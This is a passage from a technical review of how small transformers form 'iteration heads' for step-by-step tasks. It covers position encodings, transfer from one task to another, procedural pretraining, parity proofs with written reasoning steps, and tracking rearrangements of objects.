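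### What depends on learned positions

The circuit depends on learned absolute positions in ways that the training data would not reveal.

The subtraction gives a position counted from the start of the sequence, so it matches the right input only because the inputs always begin at position 1. If 16 tokens of other text came first, the end-of-input token would move from position 5 to 21, and s_2 from position 7 to 23. The subtraction would still give 23 − 21 + 1 = 3, but x_3 would now be at position 19, and the second head would fetch a token from the added text.

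Longer inputs would also be a problem. A sequence with 33 inputs has 69 tokens, but training on up to 32 inputs uses only the first 67 position vectors.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an idea of how much this kind of dependence can matter in other models. Researchers shifted all the position numbers by 16 or 64 in models that predict routing decisions. In a model with absolute positions, the shifts changed 25.7 and 28.3 percent of the predictions. When the model continued its own answers with shifted positions, its success rate fell from 0.527 to about 0.13.

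None of the 94,278 predictions changed in a model with rotary positions, a method common in large language models. The two models also differed in size and training data, but such a shift should not affect a rotary model by design. The model rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them.

Rotary positions would solve one problem for the iteration head but create another. The first head copies the position vector of the end-of-input token, and a purely rotary model adds no such vector to its tokens. As Guo and colleagues point out, rotating queries and keys changes how much attention a token gets but not the value a head copies from it. The first head could still find the end-of-input token, but it would copy the same vector wherever that token was.

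### Copying with other position encodings

The 2024 experiment seems to have no published replication, with or without learned positions. The closest later test, by Guo and colleagues, is on copying and uses a similar sequence, with a marker at the start of the input, an end-of-input token and then a second marker where the copy begins. They too describe a two-layer circuit that first finds a marker and then looks up the next input.

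Their circuit differs mainly in measuring every position from the nearest earlier marker. After the model has copied two tokens, its current position is two places after the copy marker, so it needs the token three places after the start marker. The second layer attends to the position that is one place further from its own marker than the current position is from the copy marker. Text before the start marker would make no difference. After the last token, the same rule leads to the end-of-input token, which signals the model to stop.

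Guo and colleagues store these distances by rotating the values a head copies, so the result depends on how far away the marker is. The rotation in each first-layer head repeats after a different prime number of places. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, a distance of 17 leaves the remainders 2, 3, 6 and 4. To find the next token, the model adds one to each remainder, which gives 3, 4, 7 and 5, the remainders of 18. Two distances share all four remainders only if they differ by a multiple of 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005.

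They trained this design and five standard encodings on strings of up to 2,000 letters, with three seeds each. The table gives the share of strings that each network copied without any error, including the stop, close to the maximum training length:

| Position encoding | Layers | Random letters | Long runs of one letter | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
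| Rotary | 6 | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi (attention falls with distance) | 6 | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi (some heads see only nearby tokens) | 6 | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal (fixed waves added to the tokens) | 6 | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotated values | 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

When copying random letters, a network can find its place by matching the letters it has just copied. Repeated letters make this unreliable, and most standard position encodings then do badly. For networks with no position information, Guo and colleagues prove that part of the problem comes from rounding. After enough copies of the same letter, one more copy no longer changes the network's output, so a network that has just finished copying a long run can't detect that it should stop.

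Random bits often repeat short patterns, so relying on position would also have helped the networks of Cabannes and colleagues. But their inputs were at most 32 tokens long, and none of the encodings in the table uses a learned vector for each position. The failures near 2,000 letters are therefore not evidence against the 2024 results. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the network with rotated values differs from the others in depth, width and training budget.

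The best evidence that this network uses its remainders is the length at which it fails. It correctly copied 98.0 percent of random strings between 2,008 and 5,000 letters long, which is longer than any string in its training. At 5,008 letters, just after the remainders start to repeat, it correctly copied 0.35 percent. A network that found its place by matching letters would not be expected to fail at that length.

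The three networks with rotary positions averaged 25.7 percent on strings of one repeated letter, with a standard deviation of 36.7 percentage points. With that much variation, a single run would have given a poor idea of what this encoding can do, which is also a concern for the single-seed sweeps of 2024.

### Could a rotary model form an iteration head?

A rotary model can learn to look up a position when the input specifies how far back it is. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a rotary transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer on a task without written steps. Each number in the sequence is the number of places to go back, and the token there is either another number or the letter that is the answer.

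The model learned heads that attend to the position at that distance. In the researchers' construction for such a head, all the keys point in the same direction. The current number sets the direction of the query so that, after the rotations, it lines up only with the key at the right distance. The queries and keys in one layer of the trained model were arranged similarly.

In the iterative tasks, the input needed at each step is always L places back, but no token in the sequence gives L. A rotary model could compute L at the end-of-input token, copy it from there at each step, and then attend L places back. Each of these operations depends on the one before, so this method would take three attention layers instead of two. None of these experiments tested for it.

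Such a model might still struggle with long inputs. Urrutia and colleagues compared their number task with one in which each pair of letters identifies the next pair to find, so the heads can search by content. Both the small model and larger existing language models handled much longer sequences when searching by letter than when counting places.

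## Transfer from one iterative task to another

The attention part of an iteration head doesn't depend on the successor function F, so a network that has formed an iteration head should need little more than a new F to solve a different iterative task. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by switching networks trained on copying or polynomial iteration to parity.

### From copying to parity

A two-layer network trained on copying reached 100 percent accuracy on parity in under 20 epochs when only its second MLP was retrained. The attention heads, the first MLP, the embeddings and the final linear map kept the weights they had learned on copying.

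Copying requires x_t but not the previous state, s_{t-1}, so training on it does not reward a network for making s_{t-1} available. The retrained MLP could evidently read s_{t-1} anyway. This makes sense if s_{t-1}, which is the current token, stays in the residual stream. It would be surprising if a head had to fetch it, because learning to copy does not require such a head.

Since the attention weights could not change, the network must have solved parity with lookups it had learned from the copying task. Cabannes and colleagues do not report a natural comparison, which is to train the same MLP in a network with random attention weights. That network should fail because it would have no head that finds x_t.

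### From polynomial iteration to parity

In the other experiment, the networks trained for 200 epochs on polynomial iteration with the rule sx + 1 modulo 11, and then on parity sequences. All the weights kept training after the switch. The researchers used lengths from 1 to 16 with 512 training sequences for each length, or 8,192 sequences and 32 weight updates per epoch. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

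They also reset the optimizer at the switch, setting Adam's running averages of recent gradients back to zero, so only the weights carried over from the polynomial phase to the parity phase.

| Training | Epochs on the polynomial | Epochs on parity | Weight updates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity alone | 0 | about 1,000 | about 32,000 |
| Polynomial, then parity | 200 | fewer than 30 | fewer than 7,400 |

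Sequences in the two tasks have the same lengths, so an update takes the same amount of computation in both. Training on the polynomial task and then on parity took, in total, less than a quarter of the computation used to train on parity alone. However, the figure for parity alone is an average over runs that differed a lot, so some of those networks probably learned the task much sooner.

The second layer's peakiness score, the share of positions at which the head puts more than half its weight on x_t, links the faster learning to the circuit. The iteration head had formed by the end of the 200 epochs. After the switch, the networks used the same attention pattern on parity sequences within the 30 epochs they took to solve the task. They had the pattern before they could compute parity, as one would expect if they reused it. But the score measures only where a head attends, so it can't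 show whether a network kept its old attention weights or changed them and arrived at the same pattern.

### Why parity is slow to learn alone

Parity looks like the easier task, with four combinations of state and input to learn instead of 121. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that it is slow because so many circuits can solve it. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and states 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, a network could compute the third state in any of these ways:

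| Method | Calculation | Inputs the network must fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Update the last state | s_2 + x_3 = 1 + 1 | x_3 |
| Update an earlier state | s_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1 + 0 + 1 | x_2 and x_3 |
| Add up the inputs | x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1 + 0 + 1 | x_1, x_2 and x_3 |

All three sums are 2, which is 0 modulo 2. An iteration head uses the first method, which requires the second head to focus on x_3. Adding up the inputs requires a head to spread its weight evenly. Each method contributes to the gradient, and when two of them push the same head in different directions, their contributions partly cancel and learning slows down. There should be less competition between methods for the polynomial, because its result depends on the order of the inputs and simply adding them up doesn't work.

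The researchers present this as an intuition. Their evidence is that the second layer's peakiness varied widely between parity networks, as it would if different training runs produced different circuits. Memorization may also compete with these circuits. At length 8, the 512 random training sequences contain about 86 percent of the parity test inputs but almost none of the polynomial ones.

The experiment can't rule out another possible reason. In polynomial iteration, an input of 0 always makes the next state 1, so a head that finds x_t improves predictions before the MLP has learned the rest of the rule. In parity, after the first step, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either x_t or s_{t-1} alone, so finding the input doesn't improve predictions until the MLP can also combine it with the state.

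Training networks on the rule 2s + x modulo 11 would separate the two explanations. The result depends on the order of the inputs, but neither the state nor the input alone gives any information about the next state. Networks should learn the rule quickly if competing circuits are the main problem, and slowly if the lack of partial progress is.

### What else the polynomial phase could have contributed

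No weights were frozen in the polynomial experiment, so the 200 epochs could have helped in ways that have little to do with the iteration head, a weakness the copying experiment doesn't share. The network also learned the layout of the sequences, useful vectors for the digits 0 and 1, how to find the end-of-input token and when to stop. Even a general change in weight size can speed up later training.

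Cabannes and colleagues could have separated these effects by first training some networks on a task with the same layout but no iteration, such as writing the inputs in sorted order. They don't report this control, or a test that transfers only the attention weights from the polynomial network. Reuse of the iteration head is still the most likely explanation, because the copying experiment shows that attention learned on one task can serve another. But it's unclear how much of the speed-up comes from this reuse.

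### The conjecture about code and mathematics

Adding code to a language model's training data can improve its reasoning even on problems that don't involve programming. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics contain many multistep computations, so training on them may build circuits like the iteration head, which the model can reuse on other tasks. Their conference slides, *Iteration Heads* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024), say only that the transfer result "might help explain" the benefit of adding such data.

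This is a conjecture, since the 2024 experiments didn't involve code or large models. It is right only if training on code forms such a circuit and the model also uses that circuit on text that isn't code.

Test scores alone can't settle the conjecture. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), models trained on reasoning-style data during pretraining, the long initial phase of training, outperformed a baseline without it. After a trillion tokens, the best of them gained 28.4 percent in mathematics and 9 percent in code. Those gains fit the conjecture, but they could also come from training on more worked solutions. According to *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers still lack a systematic understanding of which aspects of code help. That study separates some of these aspects by altering the code, for example by removing whitespace, shuffling comments or rewriting programs as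 pseudocode.

Procedural data allow a cleaner test because simple programs generate the sequences, so researchers know exactly which computation a model has been trained on. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on such sequences before training them on ordinary text. After 2.1 million tokens of simple operations, such as sorting a list or removing repeated items, a model needed only 55 percent of the usual web text to reach the same loss (prediction error). The same number of procedural tokens cut the data needed for documented code to 67 percent, and 10.4 million cut the data needed for mathematics to 86 percent. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, also improved.

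### Attention layers or MLPs

If the conjecture is right, much of the benefit should lie in the attention layers. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* by carrying over some trained weights in two-layer transformers and resetting the others. They first trained a network to repeat its input, then to find the value paired with a given key. Accuracy on the second task was 18.8 percent when they carried over all the weights from the first, but 99.0 percent when they carried over only the attention weights. The MLP weights learned from copying evidently interfered with retrieval, which helps explain why retraining the MLP worked so well in the 2024 copying experiment.

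Other combinations gave mixed results. The table shows average accuracy in percent for networks that started with weights from two procedural tasks. One was removing repeated items from a list. The other was predicting the next row of a cellular automaton, a row of bits in which a fixed rule updates each bit based on its own value and its neighbours' values.

| Starting weights | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
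|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing repeats, all weights | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing repeats, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Automaton, all weights | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Automaton, MLPs only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Attention from removing repeats, MLPs from automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

The last row is the best evidence that the two parts are separable, since its attention layers and MLPs come from different networks and still work well together. Reversed addition is the most iterative of the four tasks, because it writes the lowest digit first and the model can carry from one written digit to the next. Yet the network did worse on it with attention weights from removing repeats than with random ones. Some of these averages also come from runs that varied widely. On reversed addition, the standard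 deviation was 16.1 points with all the automaton weights and 31.6 with only the MLPs.

Jiang and colleagues added controls that the polynomial experiment lacked. When they shuffled the tokens within the procedural sequences, the benefit on these small tasks disappeared, so the structure of the data matters. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also sharply reduced the benefit, even though it left the sizes of the individual weights unchanged. Training a network to focus its attention more sharply did not reproduce the benefit either. The researchers conclude that the exact weights matter, but they do not explain the mechanism.

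Studies of larger models have produced conflicting results on natural language. Jiang and colleagues found that the attention layers were more useful for pure code, and the MLPs for ordinary text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found that resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most on both web text and code. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two groups used different procedural data, and Lee's group reset selected parts of a trained model while Jiang's kept only one part. Jiang's result is less favourable to the conjecture, which depends on attention circuits from code being useful on ordinary text.

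The data in Lee and colleagues' work are close to an iterative task, because each sequence shows a grid changing repeatedly under one rule. But the rule is different in every sequence, and the model has to infer it. The state is a whole grid of 36 tokens with a marker on either side, so attention has to fetch parts of the previous grid from about 38 tokens back. No new input arrives at each step. A model could learn this task without forming an iteration head.

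The researchers found 22 times as many heads that search for earlier matching text as in randomly initialized models. However, those heads search by content, whereas an iteration head looks up a position, and a random network is a weak baseline. The benefit for written reasoning was small, as accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems with 32 attempts each rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

### Do both tasks use the same heads?

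A more direct test of reuse is to identify the important heads before the switch and check whether the model still depends on them afterwards. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) did this with strings of matching brackets in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They found a small set of heads that was enough for the brackets, trained the whole model on natural language, and then removed every head outside that set. For comparison, they also tried keeping the same number of heads chosen at random. The heads from the bracket phase remained crucial to the model's performance on grammar tests.

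This is stronger evidence of reuse than a peakiness score, although matching brackets is a different skill from iterating. Hu and colleagues also had the kind of control that Cabannes and colleagues lacked, in which models trained first on random strings. These models predicted natural language worse than models with no first phase, so the benefit doesn't come from just any early training. Training first on copying, which had transferred well to parity, did not reduce the loss on natural language however long the first phase lasted. With the best bracket language, a model with a billion weights reached the same loss using 33 percent fewer tokens.

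In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied tasks closer to iteration. They trained six-layer transformers on reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits, and on a related task, such as reversed subtraction, with numbers of up to 32 digits. The networks could then often add numbers longer than any they had added in training. This did not happen when the longer task was only to copy the first number, so seeing longer inputs was not enough.

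To compare the circuits, Cai and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over a batch and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. As addition improved on longer numbers, the two tasks came to depend on more similar sets of heads. These replacements show which heads each task needs, but sharing heads is only correlated with generalizing. Results also varied a lot between the five runs for each pair of tasks.

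The same study offers some evidence about ordinary pretraining. The researchers took checkpoints of a 360-million-parameter language model from several points in its training on text and code, and trained each one on reversed addition and on finding paths through mazes. Later checkpoints generalized better to longer problems. The result doesn't separate the effect of code from that of text.

### How long to train on the first task, and whether to mix

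Cabannes and colleagues switched tasks at 200 epochs and report no other switching point. Later work suggests that the choice matters, because a network that has mastered its first task is not always the best starting point for the next. Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of the formal languages that helped peaked and then declined with further training. Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, saw the same pattern on four of five procedural tasks when they moved models to predicting molecular properties. At the largest training budgets, the models often did worse than randomly initialized ones. The researchers trace part of the problem to overspecialized MLPs.

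Large models are usually trained on code and text together rather than one after the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied mixed training in a one-layer transformer that tracks a state through a chain of updates. They showed the model every update as a single step, but included only some in longer written chains. They tested it on chains containing at least one update it had seen only as a single step.

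A mixture of single steps and chains gave better accuracy than either alone. This suggests that a model can learn part of F from isolated examples and apply it in an iteration it learned from other examples. The best share of single steps generally rose with chain length. For models trained on mathematical text, the best mixture depended on the difficulty and coverage of the reasoning data, but the researchers did not look for a shared circuit.

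## Parity of a hidden subset: why gradient descent finds the right tokens

The experiments so far show that attention settles on the input each step needs, but not why training moves it there. Proofs about simpler networks offer an explanation, mostly for k-parity, in which the answer is the parity of the bits at k of the n input positions. These positions stay the same throughout training and testing but aren't given to the model, so it has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to combine them.

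### Two ways to write out the steps

Suppose n = 6, k = 4 and the hidden positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. They add up to 3, so the answer is 1. Changing x_2 or x_5 makes no difference.

Wen and colleagues write the steps as a running parity that takes in one hidden bit at a time. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use a tree instead, in which the model first combines the hidden bits in pairs and then combines the results:

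| Written token | Running parity | Tree of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First | x_1 = 1 | x_1 + x_3 = 1 |
| Second | 1 + x_3 = 1 | x_4 + x_6 = 2, which is 0 modulo 2 |
| Third | 1 + x_4 = 2, which is 0 modulo 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Fourth | 0 + x_6 = 1 | |

The running parity is an iterative task like the earlier ones, except that step t needs the t-th hidden input instead of x_t. In the tree, the second token doesn't depend on the first, and the third depends on both. When k is a power of two, a tree over k bits has k − 1 written tokens in log₂ k levels.

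### Why the final answer alone is a poor guide

There are 15 ways to choose four positions out of six, but about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 out of 64. The number of possibilities alone does not make the hidden positions hard to find, because each training example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can find the positions from a number of examples proportional to n.

Gradient descent averages over the examples to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, rather than solving equations. With random inputs, the answer is uncorrelated with any one bit, any pair of bits, or even any three of the four hidden bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is hidden.

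Kim and Suzuki make this precise with a bound from earlier work. If M subsets are possible and F limits the size of the model's gradients, the variance of the gradient of the loss across the subsets is at most F²/M. When M is extremely large, a tiny error in computing the gradient can hide the differences between subsets. They prove that a model trained only on final answers therefore does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of updates, provided that k grows in proportion to n.

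This result requires the errors in the gradient to be of a particular, unhelpful kind, not just random rounding, and the number of training examples to be exponential in n. With polynomially many examples, the proven minimum number of updates is only a small power of n, because parities that are uncorrelated over all inputs can be correlated by chance in a limited sample.

### How one update finds the right pair

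Kim and Suzuki's transformer has one layer with one attention head. It represents a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1, so the parity of several bits is their product. In the example, the three written tokens are x_7 = x_1x_3, x_8 = x_4x_6 and x_9 = x_7x_8.

The head averages tokens, and the MLP applies a fixed function φ to the average, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. Two equal tokens average to 1 or −1, so φ gives 1. Two different tokens average to 0, so φ gives −1. In both cases the output is the product of the two tokens. The network therefore computes each step correctly if its head splits the weight evenly between the right pair, so training only has to find that pair.

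All attention scores start at zero, so the head initially averages over every earlier token. This average is usually close to 0, where φ(z) is approximately −1 + cz² for some constant c. Squaring an average of tokens produces the product of every pair of them, and these products let the gradient detect pairs. For the score between written token m and an earlier token j, the main part of the gradient contains the average over all training examples of

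x_m · x_j · x_a

for every earlier token a.

For example, when m = 7, x_7 = x_1x_3. For j = 1 and a = 3, the product is x_1x_3 · x_1 · x_3, which equals 1 in every example because each factor appears twice. For j = 2, no choice of a cancels all the factors, so the product is +1 about as often as −1 and its average is close to 0. The update therefore raises the scores of tokens 1 and 3 and leaves the others almost unchanged.

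The same calculation works further up the tree, where tokens 7 and 8 cancel x_9 exactly. No earlier token equals x_3x_4x_6, so token 1 has no partner, even though x_1 is one of the hidden bits. If the training error covered only the final answer and the sequence contained no intermediate parities, no pair of tokens would cancel that answer and this signal would be missing.

The calculation also shows how many examples the method needs. Each score involves about n of these averages. With N examples, one of the averages for the right tokens is exactly 1, and the rest differ from 0 by roughly 1/√N. In the worst case these deviations add up to n/√N, which is small compared with 1 only if N is larger than n². Kim and Suzuki therefore require slightly more than n² examples. The useful part of the gradient is of order 1/n², so they also use a learning rate slightly larger than n².

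After one update, the head puts about half its weight on each of the two right tokens, and the total weight on the others is vanishingly small for large n. One update is enough for all the steps because of teacher forcing. The network receives the correct x_7 and x_8 while it learns x_9, even though it can't yet compute them itself.

### When the network learns from its own steps

Without teacher forcing, the network has to use its own x_7 and x_8. At the start of training, its head averages over everything, so it writes nearly −1 for both tokens whatever the input. These values carry no information about the hidden bits, so the network can't learn x_9 from them. Errors from the lower levels also distort the gradients for the higher ones.

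Kim and Suzuki make three changes to deal with this. They let each level of the tree attend only to lower levels, so an error passes through at most log₂ k levels instead of k − 1 steps. They round the attention scores to whole numbers after each update, which removes small disturbances. They also run the network on extra random, unlabeled inputs, and if some token at one level is close to −1 on all of them, a filter sets the next level's output to zero.

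With these changes, the network learns one level per update. In the example, it learns x_7 and x_8 in the first update and x_9 in the second. A tree over 32 hidden bits takes five updates.

Kim and Suzuki compare the filter to the self-consistency checks that researchers use with large language models, but the filter only detects tokens that barely vary. If the network wrote the parity of the wrong two bits, the output would vary and the filter would let it through. In their proof, the correct training labels, not the filter, steer attention to the right pair.

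They also trained the network with smaller learning rates on 100,000 examples of 64 bits. The table shows which versions solved the task:

| Training method | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | No | No |
| Own steps, no filter | Yes | No | No |
| Own steps, with filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher forcing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The network trained on final answers barely changed its uniform attention, and using several layers didn't help. The network with the filter learned in visible stages, one level at a time. The filter in the experiments checked whether any attention weight exceeded 0.4, while the one in the proof looks at outputs on extra inputs. The experiments therefore support the claim that the network learns the levels in order, but they don't test the check that the theorem uses.

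### One hidden input at a time

In the tree, attention has to find two tokens for each step. With a running parity, it has to find only one, because the other is already at the current position. In Wen and colleagues' proof, the MLP receives the current token's vector alongside the attention head's output. With six inputs, the end-of-input token is at position 7 and s_2 is at position 9. At position 9, the head only needs to fetch x_4 for the model to write s_3.

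This is the division of labour in an iteration head, but one layer is enough because the number of inputs never changes.

It is still not obvious how training gets started. As with ordinary parity, having attention find the input doesn't help until the MLP can combine it with the state, and the MLP can't learn to combine them until attention provides the input.

The random starting weights of the MLP resolve this circularity in the proof. Each neuron responds to only some combinations of position and bit value, so different sets of neurons are active when s_2 = 0 and when s_2 = 1. The MLP therefore behaves like a separate linear function in each case. s_3 equals x_4 when s_2 = 0 and the opposite of x_4 when s_2 = 1. Within each case, x_4 is the only earlier token that correlates with s_3.

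Training then takes three updates. In the first, the head still averages over all tokens, but the MLP weights pick up the correlation with x_4. In the second, the gradient raises the attention score of x_4 most, because the MLP has begun to use that token, and almost all the attention weight moves to it. In the third, the MLP learns the exact rule from the current state and the input it now receives.

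The proof depends on each written token having a simple relation to a single input once the current token is known. Wen and colleagues call this sparse dependence. If the training data give only the final answer, no single input correlates with that answer when k is greater than 1, so the first update has no correlation to learn from.

### From exponential to polynomial

Wen and colleagues prove that the number of examples their network needs grows almost in proportion to n with written steps, but exponentially with k without them. The second result assumes that training passes over the data a limited number of times and that the network is too small to store much information about past examples. They also prove that, for a fixed n, a one-layer network of this size can represent the answer without written steps, so the obstacle is finding the right weights.

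These theorems don't cover networks as small as those in the experiments. The positive result applies when k is between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With natural logarithms and δ = 0.1, even k = 1 falls in this range only when n exceeds about 23,000. The experiments used at most 100 inputs, so their results are evidence separate from the theorems.

In these experiments, Wen and colleagues trained standard transformers based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With 30 inputs and up to four hidden bits, the number of examples needed without written steps rose exponentially with k, whether the network had one layer or four. Larger problems gave these results:

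| Inputs | Hidden bits | With written steps | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 to 100 | Solved, with examples growing roughly in proportion to k | Not solved within 10 million examples for k = 4 or more |
| 20 | 6 | Solved in 5 passes over 10,000 examples | Solved by most networks within 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples |
| 20 | 12 | Solved in 6 passes over 10,000 examples | Not solved after processing 10 million examples |

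The networks in the first row had a single layer and a single head. Another such network, trained with 40 inputs and 20 hidden bits, attended mainly to the first hidden bit at the first step, the second at the second step, and so on. In a network with two layers of two heads each, the first layer showed the same pattern, while the second spread its attention almost evenly. An iteration head would use both layers, but this task needs only one lookup.

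The second row shows that repeating examples can make up for missing steps. A larger training set wasn't always better. A four-layer network learned the task from 50,000 examples without written steps but failed with a million. This may be related to Kim and Suzuki's result that a larger sample makes the subsets harder to tell apart because it removes chance correlations. Neither group tested that link.

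Wen and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was by computing its normalized entropy, which is 0 when a head puts all its weight on one token and 1 when it spreads the weight evenly. In the successful run without written steps, the entropy fell while the error was still on a plateau, and accuracy jumped afterwards. In the failed run, the entropy stayed high. This order fits the proof, but the researchers did not test whether forcing attention to concentrate would speed up learning.

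They also applied this measure to Qwen2-7B, a pretrained language model, using grade-school mathematics problems. Its attention was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions than when it gave only the answer. But the measure takes the lowest entropy at any token in each text, so some of the difference could arise because worked solutions are longer and have more chances for a low value. When both models were given the same worked solutions, which removes this problem, a version of Qwen2-7B with further training in mathematics had lower entropy than the original. Even so, the measure doesn't show which tokens the heads attend to, so it can't identify an iteration head.

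### Parity over all the bits

When k equals n, there is only one possible target, so the argument about telling subsets apart no longer applies. Yet Cabannes and colleagues found that small networks still had trouble with full parity. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh offer a different account, based on how sensitive a solution is to small changes in its weights.

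They measure sensitivity by sharpness, which is high if the error rises steeply when the weights move slightly. In a network they built by hand, sharpness grows no faster than the cube of the number of bits the network combines at once. A full parity over 32 bits combines all 32, while one written step combines two, the current state and the next input, so the cube is 4,096 times larger for the full parity.

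A standard type of theorem, called PAC-Bayes, turns small weights and low sharpness into a limit on the error for new inputs. In simplified form, the probability of a wrong final answer is at most

4n · exp(−a + b(2)) with written steps,

4 · exp(−a + b(n)) without them.

Here a is proportional to the number of training examples, and b(D) combines the sharpness and weight size of the hand-built network for parities over D bits. The factor n in the first bound comes from adding up the chance of an error at each of n steps. In the second bound, the length affects the exponent, and Lintilhac and Shaikh argue that b(n) is at least n times b(2). They therefore describe the bound as linear in the length with written steps and exponential without them.

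Because b(2) also depends on the input length n, partly through the square of log n, the first bound grows faster than linearly when the training set is fixed. The growth would be linear only if b(2) did not change with n.

The argument also assumes that the learner fits every training example with a solution whose weights are no larger, and whose sharpness is no higher, than the hand-built network's. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. Penalizing both quantities wouldn't guarantee it either, because a learner could lower one at the expense of the other.

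Lintilhac and Shaikh support the assumption by training networks with 20 inputs. Both quantities were about a hundred times smaller in the trained networks than in the hand-built ones. These tests covered functions that combine at most five bits, and some of the five-bit runs failed to converge. The assumption is therefore plausible for a single written parity step but untested for a full parity over 20 bits in one pass.

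The numerical guarantee is also loose. For a function made of ten two-bit parities on 20 inputs, it becomes informative at 8,192 examples if the researchers measure one part of the bound on the hand-built network, but only at about two billion if they derive that part mathematically.

### What training has to find in each model

The hand-built network for written steps uses position labels that repeat every n positions. In the earlier full-parity example with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, position 7 has the same label as position 3. The head at position 7 attends equally to both positions, so it averages s_2 = 1 and x_3 = 1. The MLP maps an average of 0 or 1 to 0 and an average of 1/2 to 1, which gives s_3 = 0. The previous state is at the current position, as in an iteration head, but it reaches the MLP through attention.

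The three models simplify the standard transformer in different ways:

| Model | How an earlier result reaches the MLP | What training changes | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Suzuki | Attention fetches it from an earlier position | Attention scores only | Fixed MLP, no residual connection, attention based only on position |
| Wen and colleagues | The MLP reads it at the current position | Attention scores and the MLP's first set of weights | Fixed embeddings and output weights, no normalization layers, current vector and attention output kept separate |
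| Lintilhac and Shaikh | Attention copies it from the current position | Not modelled; the proof compares the learner with fixed weights | Attention based only on position, repeating position labels, no normalization layers |

The missing residual connection matters most in Kim and Suzuki's model. A standard transformer would write x_9 from the position that holds x_8. The residual connection would make x_8 available there, so a head would only have to fetch x_7. With eight hidden bits, though, the first token of the second level follows the last token of the first level, which isn't one of its operands. A head would have to fetch two earlier results even with a residual connection. How a model reads its earlier results therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as on the architecture.

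Kim and Suzuki's trained networks also give fairly direct evidence of what attention does. Only the attention scores change during training, so a network can't solve the task unless its head attends to the right tokens. Wen and colleagues instead trained standard transformers, in which every part could learn, and they observed the attention pattern without blocking it.

All three proofs also fix the number of inputs. In the last one, positions 7 and 3 share a label only because the input has four bits. With five bits, position 7 would share a label with position 2. The proofs explain how attention can learn to focus on a token at a known position, but not how a network learns position subtraction.

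## State tracking in groups: fetching the input and computing the next state

Parity has only two states, so the MLP has little to learn once attention has found the right input. Several research teams have instead trained transformers to track rearrangements of objects, which gives the MLP a much larger rule to learn. These experiments show more clearly which part of the network fetches the input and which part applies the rule.

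### Three objects and a sequence of swaps

Suppose three objects start in the order A, B, C. Each input swaps the objects in two places, and the model writes the new arrangement as a single token after each swap:

| Step | Input | Previous state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap places 1 and 2 | ABC | BAC |
| 2 | Swap places 2 and 3 | BAC | BCA |
| 3 | Swap places 1 and 2 | BCA | CBA |

The order of the inputs matters. Doing the second swap before the first gives ACB and then CAB, not BCA.

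The six ways to rearrange three objects form a group, because doing one and then another gives one of the six, and each can be undone. Parity is a group with two elements. Polynomial iteration is not a group, since an input of 0 turns every state into 1, and the earlier state can't be recovered. In a group, the same input never turns two different states into the same state, so one wrong state makes all the later ones wrong unless the model happens to make another mistake that cancels the first.

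### Why some groups are harder than parity

Without written steps, the difficulty of a group depends on whether a network can reduce it to counting. With three objects, it could first count the swaps. After an even number of swaps, the arrangement is ABC, BCA or CAB, and after an odd number it is one of the other three. A second count, with plus or minus signs that depend on the first, then determines which of the three it is. Groups that break down into counts this way are called solvable, and Liu and colleagues proved that the number of layers needed for them does not have to grow with the input length.

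The smallest group that isn't solvable is A5, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. It has no equivalent of the first count. In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking such a group is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which includes evaluating logical formulas. Most complexity theorists believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can't solve these problems for inputs of every length without written steps.

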